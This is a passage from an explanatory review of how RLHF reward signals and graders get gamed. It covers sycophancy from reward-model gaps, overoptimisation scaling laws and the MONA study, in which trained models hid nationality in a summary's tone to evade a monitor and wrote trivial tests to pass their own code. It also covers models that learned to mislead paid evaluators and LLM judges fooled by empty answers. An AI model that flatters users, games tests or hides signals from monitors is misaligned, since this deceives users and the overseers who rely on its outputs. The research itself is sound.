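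The bias favours whatever the user believes, so a developer can't cancel it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side of a debate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers, because a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will prefer answers that confirm it. They did not test this, but if they are right, feedback from users is riskier than feedback from independent raters.

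### How common the gaps are

The theory does not establish how often reward models favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues measured it. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

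On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no safer. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the other 60–70% of prompts, corrections had the higher average reward, so more optimisation should make the model more truthful there.

To test this prediction, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap, drew answers to each one from a different model and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. This is partly expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. But the gap was measured on answers written to instructions, and it still predicted the drift in answers that another model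 gave without such instructions. An existing model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the measured gaps.

The figure of 30–40% is less certain than the direction of drift. Shapira and colleagues admit that the two instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, so a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to be rewarding agreement. One of their sample prompts is a question about the model's favourite colour, which has no factually wrong answer. The reward models are also much smaller than those companies often use.

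These results help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that choosing the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of three forms of sycophancy. A reward model that scores corrections above sycophantic answers on most of the tested prompts would have that effect. Stronger optimisation therefore does not always increase sycophancy, but to predict the effect, a developer has to know which kind of answer the reward model scores higher for each kind of prompt.

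### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A gap on one kind of prompt may not reduce overall quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then all at OpenAI, measured the overall effect in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which the team used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

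The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two formulas fitted the curves, one for choosing the best of $N$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$Q_{\text{best}} = d\,(u - w\,d) \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{RL}} = d\,(u' - w'\log d)$$

$Q$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants $u$, $w$, $u'$ and $w'$ depend on the proxy. The first term in each formula is the early gain, and the second is the loss that eventually exceeds it. By these formulas, best-of-$N$ selection loses its entire gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its own. Beyond that, the optimised model is worse than the starting model. The team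 chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and its predictions matched the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The team also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model $k$ times during training adds $w'd\log k$ to the final score. Regular relabelling should therefore help, but with diminishing returns.

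These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the grader it imitates. The gold model was right by definition, but human raters also approve errors, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton say that their set-up leaves out this problem. Their results therefore support the narrower claim that optimising without limit against a model of raters' preferences would be unsafe even if the raters were perfect.

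Later work found a similar decline without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known bias leaves others to exploit.

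Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, addressed a question that the 2022 work had left unsettled, namely how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They treat the true quality of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2qn)\}}$$

Here $D$ is the permitted KL divergence, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $q$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $n$ comparisons cover at most $2n$ answers and provide no information about the rest. If $q$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations. Ten million comparisons, a thousand times as many, raise that limit by only about half, to 4.9.

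Aouad and colleagues labelled comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of them. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $n$, as predicted, though a plain logarithm often fitted nearly as well. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments used no human labels and trained no policies, so it is still unclear how well the law describes real RLHF.

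### A penalty for agreement

If a reward gap causes the drift, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays closest to the result of ordinary training without agreeing with false claims more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that the developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim:

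$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the 55-to-45 example, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the gap at any pressure, and agreement stays at 20%. With the charming answers, the penalty has to change with the pressure, from zero at a pressure of 1 to about 0.47 at a pressure of 3. If a developer set it at 0.47 and then trained at a pressure of 4, agreement would rise to 53%.

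The penalty also depends on information that the developer may not have. Someone must know which claims are false, and a detector must recognise agreement even when the answer only implies it or omits awkward facts. The detector is another grader, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against it may exploit its errors too. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also propose a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average, but it would be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

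They did not test the penalty but cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy in the best of $N$ answers. That supports the general idea, but nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Limits on drift

Developers can limit drift, for instance with the KL penalty described earlier, without knowing the grader's biases, but doing so restrains useful changes as much as harmful ones. On prompts where the reward favours correction, it also prevents the model from becoming more truthful.

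Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although they note that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping still avoids the decline if the developer knows where the peak is. In an experiment the developer can find the peak from the gold score, but in real training they see mainly the proxy's score, which keeps rising. A rough guide, based on the result of Aouad and colleagues, is to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and $q$ at 1%, any divergence beyond about 5.3 can't raise their ceiling and only adds risk.

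A limit of that size would not prevent the flattery in the worked example. When agreement rises from 20% to 65%, the KL divergence on that prompt is only about 0.5, whereas choosing the best of 16 answers usually counts as a divergence of 1.8. A small, targeted change can therefore do a lot of harm within a generous limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton make the same general point, and add that divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-$N$ selection for a similar gain.

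### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

A model that acts in several steps can also use an early step to make a later grade easier to earn. In the Google DeepMind study *MONA* (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove the incentive to do this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. At step $i$ it maximises the first expression below, where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, while MONA maximises the second:

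$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad r_i + a_i$$

The approval $a_i$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, which the overseer makes before anyone has seen the consequences. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The model gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to corrupt a later grade.

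Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but failed a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so the difference came only from whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

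In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

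The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task after one success. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The method works only if approval doesn't depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The summaries again carried hidden signs of nationality, because the copy responded to them. Approval from a prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without reporting it. Basing approval on the final outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, examines the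 open question of how much dependence on outcomes is safe.

Relying on an overseer's forecast is the opposite of what Silver and Sutton recommend, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it may hold a model back. Their example is a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so a model trained with MONA would probably not have found it. Surprising moves are welcome in Go because the reward measures exactly what the designers want. Where the reward is flawed, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or may have fooled the grader, and the overseer can't always tell which. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA unnecessary for current systems and recommended closer monitoring instead.

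MONA also brings back the human judgement that automatic checks were meant to replace. An overseer who likes confident plans will approve them, and training still rewards the model for making its current step look better than it is. The method can't prevent single-step tricks, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Sycophancy in a single answer is another, so MONA would not change the result of the worked example.

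## Does paying graders for accuracy make them catch errors?

Paying an overseer for accuracy may get her to read plans she would otherwise approve unread, but it may not change her mind about plans she sincerely likes. Researchers could therefore test the judgement view against the incentives view by paying graders for correct verdicts and counting the errors they still approve. A few experiments come close to this, although none was designed to compare the two views.

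### Three minutes and three dollars

In the study by Wen and colleagues, whose programming task appeared earlier, a correct verdict earned much more than a wrong one. Their other task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. She earned $3 if she was correct and $1.50 if she wasn't. The students who judged programs had ten minutes for each, and their pay also depended on how sure they said they were:

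| Stated confidence | Pay if the verdict is right | Pay if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

The graders were ten programmers and 35 freelance readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For each task, they judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Wen and colleagues balanced the sample so that roughly half the outputs were wrong, which made errors common enough for checking to be worthwhile. A reader who guessed would average $2.25 per question. Checking that always found the right answer would add 75 cents per question, or $15 an hour, to pay that was already good.

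The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Measure, before and after training | Reading, reward from verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
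| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions don't explain the rise of 24.1 points in the first column or 18.3 points in the last. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half of the time, which is worse than chance.

Laziness doesn't explain the rise in errors either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't account for the rise in the average.

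Wen and colleagues had also removed the least careful people beforehand. After a trial of ten tasks each, they kept 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. They dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with the model blindly, and programmers who cheated with a chatbot or wrote careless tests. Some of the people they hired clearly did approve answers without checking, but the results cover only those who had shown in the trial that they would try.

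The programmers' confidence ratings suggest that they did not closely maximize their pay. Someone who thinks a verdict has a 75% chance of being right would earn $7 on average by claiming certainty and only $3.50 by reporting 75%. Yet when the model's training led programmers to approve more wrong programs, they mostly did so at 75% confidence. Perhaps they disliked the risk or never calculated the payoffs. Wen and colleagues say that they designed the payments to discourage "unsure" verdicts and that the confidence figures are not true probabilities.

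The study had no group on flat pay, so it doesn't show how many errors the bonus prevented. But screened, hard-working evaluators with a financial reason to be accurate still approved between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs.

### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before training, the model gave the wrong answer with vague reasoning about costs. After training, it gave the same answer with invented statistics about billions of dollars in economic benefits. An evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

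In other cases the trained model used real sentences from the passage to support a conclusion they didn't justify. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and the flaws in its reasoning were harder to see.

A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An evaluator could read a fifth of it in three minutes. She might still catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but she would have to read the surrounding text to see that a genuine quotation is misleading.

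The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, and it became good at passing the simple tests that people write. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program was easier to reject, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

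The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which the code passed. Many evaluators first looked for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Their probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage programs.

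They also trained models by rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test, and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than before. Readers often answered "unsure", because training had improved the model's answers but not its explanations. Programmers' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. Rewarding correctness therefore prevented many of the false approvals that the evaluators' bonuses had not prevented.

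### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended effect of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the experiment's code made the training unrealistic. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll co-wrote the simulation of user feedback described earlier. But they question how much this experiment shows about training on paid raters' verdicts.

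They first ran the published code for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original study, the reward rose while true accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, "A" in some runs and "B" in others.

Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the obvious way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively.

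Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They asked it to reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the limited information as part of the design, because people who grade answers in practice have limited information too. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper never mentions that some passages were cut and others were missing.

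The corrected run is good evidence that the original set-up exaggerated the effect, but it doesn't settle why. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues left passages cut or missing, as in the original set-up, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they say in their summary that it is. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to persuade, and nobody showed its arguments to people.

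The programming result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain that model to measure the effect.

The human evaluators in the reading task had the passage in front of them and could earn a bonus for being right, yet they approved most of the wrong answers. The dispute is about how the model came to write misleading arguments. That matters less for the question of pay, because the evaluators would have approved the same answers however the model had learned to write them.

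### Reviewing an AI's suggestions for a bonus

Unlike Wen and colleagues' study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared people who were offered a bonus with people who weren't. The 2,784 participants were American workers on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse-gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, to control which ones were wrong.

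All workers earned £1.95 for the task, and a random half could earn another 75p if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy, though workers who received it rejected slightly more figures, including some correct ones.

Beck and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers may already have been doing their best, or the task may have been too hard for extra effort to help. The bonus may also have been too small or seemed out of reach. A rough calculation suggests it may well have been too small. A typical worker had a 10% chance of winning 75p, which is worth 7.5p on average. Workers spent about nine minutes on the ten tables and earned basic pay of roughly 20p a minute, so the bonus was worth less than half a minute of work. Like the cutoff bonuses discussed earlier, it also gave little incentive to anyone who expected to finish well outside the top 10%.

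The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small prize does little, but only weak evidence about larger payments. Earlier research is divided. Beck and colleagues cite one study in which performance pay increased engagement and two that found no effect. They also report that higher flat pay has not consistently improved labels.

Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this small extra task changed behaviour more than the prize did. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they approved more wrong ones but also challenged fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate than the other half, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

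This partly supports the incentives view, since workers avoided the verdict that took more effort. Having to correct rejected suggestions may have had more effect than the bonus because it followed every rejection, whereas most workers would never receive the bonus. Although accuracy didn't change, false approvals became more common, which matters to a developer who cares mainly about those errors. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of workers judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create extra work for the judge.

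They also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had almost no effect on how workers handled the remaining seven. On the incentives view, people should check more carefully after seeing many errors and less carefully after seeing none. Three tables may be too few to produce either change, and workers learn nothing from errors they miss.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably approved more of the wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

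The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have been more careful for some other reason. But they did assign the bonus at random, so a difference in pay does not explain the gap. Part of the problem may be that some people trust the source of an answer, which fits the judgement view better. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

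### Announced and hidden planted questions

Paying a bonus for accuracy requires a way to measure it, and planted questions are a common one. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if raters can recognise them. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were planted.

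For 45 people, a note identified the planted pairs as an attention check and gave the answer to select. The other 45 saw the same two pairs without the note. Everyone had been told in advance that a bonus worth half the basic payment depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions.

Liu and colleagues then compared people who got both planted questions right with people who missed at least one. The table shows how accurate each group was on the seven ordinary questions.

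| Type of planted question | Passed both | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

Hidden questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better than explicit instructions did. This is plausible, because a rater can follow an explicit instruction without judging anything. But the gap between careful and careless raters was only about four points wider on the hidden questions, or less than a third of a question per person. With 45 people of each type, that difference could easily be chance.

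The experiment tested whether planted questions identify good raters, not whether they make raters better. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment cannot show what effect the bonus had. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company could use planted questions to find its best raters and then reward them for even better work, but they did not test this.

Two planted questions are also very few. A rater who answers by coin flip has a one-in-four chance of passing both, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or as many as a hundred.

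The researchers choose planted questions by finding the pairs of answers for which a reward model is most certain which one people would prefer. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice on more than 90% of its most certain pairs. The method is cheap and picks questions with answers clear enough to test whether graders are paying attention.

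It works less well for finding raters who can resist a convincing falsehood. If a reward model has learned to prefer confident answers, it may be most certain when it picks a confident answer over a hesitant one, even when the hesitant one is right. The answer key would then be wrong, and careful raters would fail. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the questions the reward model selects, which would help if the experts had time to check the facts.

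### Effort and ability

Pay can persuade a rater to examine more answers, but it doesn't by itself help her to recognise an error. Suppose that she properly examines a share $\eta$ of the answers and approves the rest unread, and that a proper examination reveals an error with probability $a$. She then catches a share

$$\eta \times a$$

of the errors. A bonus can at most raise $\eta$ to 1. If $a$ is 80%, moving from half of the answers to all of them doubles her catch from 40% to 80%. If $a$ is 30%, the same extra effort raises it from 15% to 30%, and she still approves 70% of the wrong answers.

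Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error, and their results show how much $a$ can vary within one task:

| What was wrong with the suggested figure | Share of workers who rejected it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category of emissions | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

Workers who spotted swapped digits were evidently looking at the tables, yet most of them missed the conceptual error. On another table, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers got it right, and offering them more money would not have taught them the difference between the two methods.

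It isn't always clear whether workers miss errors for lack of effort or lack of ability. The definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen, so a defender of the incentives view could say that workers missed the conceptual error because they didn't bother to read them. In the raw data, workers who took longer were no more accurate. But when Beck and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, slower workers did somewhat better, though they also rejected more correct figures.

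A shortage of time also lowers $a$. The readers in the study by Wen and colleagues used their full three minutes, and a larger bonus would not have given them more time. Missing information can reduce $a$ to zero, as it did for the simulated users who did not know their booking had failed. A company can pay for greater ability through longer deadlines, better tools or expert raters, but a bonus for accuracy would not have the same effect.

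Persuasive training could reduce both quantities. An answer that looks obviously right gives a rater less reason to examine it, and well-hidden flaws are harder to find when she does. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators' measured effort stayed level or rose slightly while their error rate went up, which suggests that the fall was mainly in $a$. That broadly favours the judgement view, though it doesn't show that evaluators preferred confident answers, since they may have lacked the time to refute them.

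### An experiment on pay, time and training

Each of these studies changed something that the others held fixed:

| Study | Pay for accuracy | Time allowed | What people graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Same schedule for everyone on a task | Fixed for each task | Outputs from before and after training |
| Beck and colleagues | Bonus offered to a random half | Not varied | Suggestions chosen by the researchers |
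| Liu and colleagues | Same bonus for everyone | Not varied | Existing pairs of answers |

This is not a criticism of the studies, which had different aims. Wen and colleagues wanted to know how training affects evaluators, and paid the evaluators a bonus only to make sure they tried. Beck and colleagues needed to control the errors in the suggestions, so they couldn't use a model that changes during the experiment. Liu and colleagues were testing the questions.

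To settle this, researchers could randomly assign raters to flat pay or an accuracy bonus, and give them either three or fifteen minutes. Average hourly earnings should be the same in all four groups, so that the two pay schemes differ only in whether they reward accuracy. Raters should not be screened for diligence, because screening removes the people a bonus is most likely to affect. Each group's verdicts would train a separate reward model, which would then train a copy of the same policy, with the full passage available throughout. Finally, new raters under each of the four conditions would judge outputs from all the policies, the untrained model, and a model trained on true correctness.

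If the incentives view is right, the bonus should reduce false approvals even when raters have only three minutes, and the policy trained on their verdicts should mislead people less. If the main problem is sincere misjudgement, the bonus should make raters work harder but approve nearly as many errors, even with fifteen minutes. A third possibility is that the bonus helps only raters who have enough time to check. This is the most plausible result given the existing evidence, because raters in these studies caught simple errors fairly well but did badly when they lacked time or knowledge.

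The rating time required is probably one reason nobody has done this. Wen and colleagues used about 8,500 verdicts to train their reward model for the reading task. Collecting that many from each of the four groups would take about 5,100 hours, compared with 150 hours for their human study, and judging the trained policies would take more.

A smaller experiment could reuse the outputs that Wen and colleagues collected and vary only pay and time. With 250 questions, two versions of the model and three raters per output in each group, it would take about 900 hours. That sample would be roughly large enough to detect a ten-point change in the false-positive rate for each version, but the experiment would not show what a model learns from the verdicts of better-paid raters. Half of the outputs in the original sample were wrong, so researchers would also need to test a lower share, because a bonus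 for accuracy gives raters less reason to check when errors are rare.

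## Do automated graders approve fewer errors than people?

Replacing paid raters with language-model judges doesn't eliminate the problem, because these judges also approve wrong answers. On some tasks, they approve most of the wrong answers they grade. This suggests that graders don't approve errors only because checking isn't worth the effort.

### Approving valid and invalid work alike

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students and had 14 language models write comments to help the students fix them. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes.

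Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones, a false-positive rate above 75%. This happened even though each judge had the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results. The instructions also warned that comments might be invalid and asked for a short analysis before each verdict.

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that approves 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones is still right 91% of the time.

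Suppose the same judge grades a harder batch in which 60 of 100 answers are right. It approves about 58 of the right answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so it grades 88% of the batch as right. Its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right, because 66% of the approved answers are right, compared with 60% of the whole batch. Its rejections are more useful, since about four in five rejected answers are wrong.

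### Correcting a judge's score

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can work back from its score to the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that two statisticians published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of all answers that the judge approves, $q_1$ the share of right answers that it approves, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The estimated share of right answers is

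$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the judge above, this gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 0.96 − 1), or 60%. A judge's raw score is too high when the true share of right answers is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, and too low above it. For this lenient judge that threshold is 95%, so its raw score is too high for all but the best models.

To estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, the developer needs a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. With a lenient judge, small errors in these estimates change the corrected score a lot. Estimating $q_0$ at 20% instead of 25% would give a corrected score of 47.5%, and estimating it at 30% would give 68%.

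Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers leaves a margin of error of about 20 points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. If the developer ignored the judge and had people grade 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be only about seven points. With a judge that classified 95% of both right and wrong answers correctly, the same calibration set would leave a margin of about three and a half points, so the correction is most useful when the judge is already accurate.

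Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example where about 200 labelled answers produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge there approves 30% of wrong answers and gives a score of 30%, so the corrected score is zero and the formula cuts off the lower half of the interval. To save labels, they suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

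The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new answers as on the calibration set. Jain and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call strong, in a method that jointly estimates each model's quality and each judge's error rates. Without human labels, the method's estimates of a model's share of valid comments were off by up to 15.8 percentage points. With human labels for five models, the largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

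Both methods correct an average and can't identify which answers the judge wrongly approved. A developer can use them to report how good a model is, but not to correct the reward that a wrong answer gets in training.

### Approval for empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a more basic failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They noticed it when a model in training began to answer questions with little more than "Solution" and its judge kept approving the answers. They then tested a range of judges on ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The questions came from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. The judges were given the correct answers for comparison, so the empty ones should have been easy to reject.

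| Judge | Average share of empty answers approved | Highest share for any answer and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, an earlier trained judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B, retrained | 0.8% | 5.4% |
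| Master-RM 7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the approval rates as reaching 80%, but their detailed results include higher ones. The rate for "Thought process:" reached 91%, and Llama 3 70B approved a blank space as the answer to 95% of the olympiad questions.

The two Master-RM judges were trained on 160,000 ordinary graded answers and 20,000 one-sentence answers labelled wrong. Each of these added answers was the first sentence of a solution written by GPT-4o-mini, and none of the ten test answers was among them. The earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, started from the same 7B model and used only the ordinary examples. It had already brought the average down from 12.6% to 1.1%, so ordinary training as a judge accounts for most of the improvement. The extra examples mainly dealt with the remaining weaknesses.

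The retrained judges achieved this without becoming stricter in general. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of difficult grading decisions labeled by people, the smaller retrained judge was 84.4% accurate, compared with 82.5% for the earlier judge and 84.3% for GPT-4o.

Changes to the prompt were less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, the average false approval rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B version. Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the answer and the key, cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning.

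Nobody has established why judges approve answers with no content. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported in *Judging the Judges* that some judges accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. They suggested that a judge given no real answer may grade the answer key instead.

### Flattery, claimed majorities and objections

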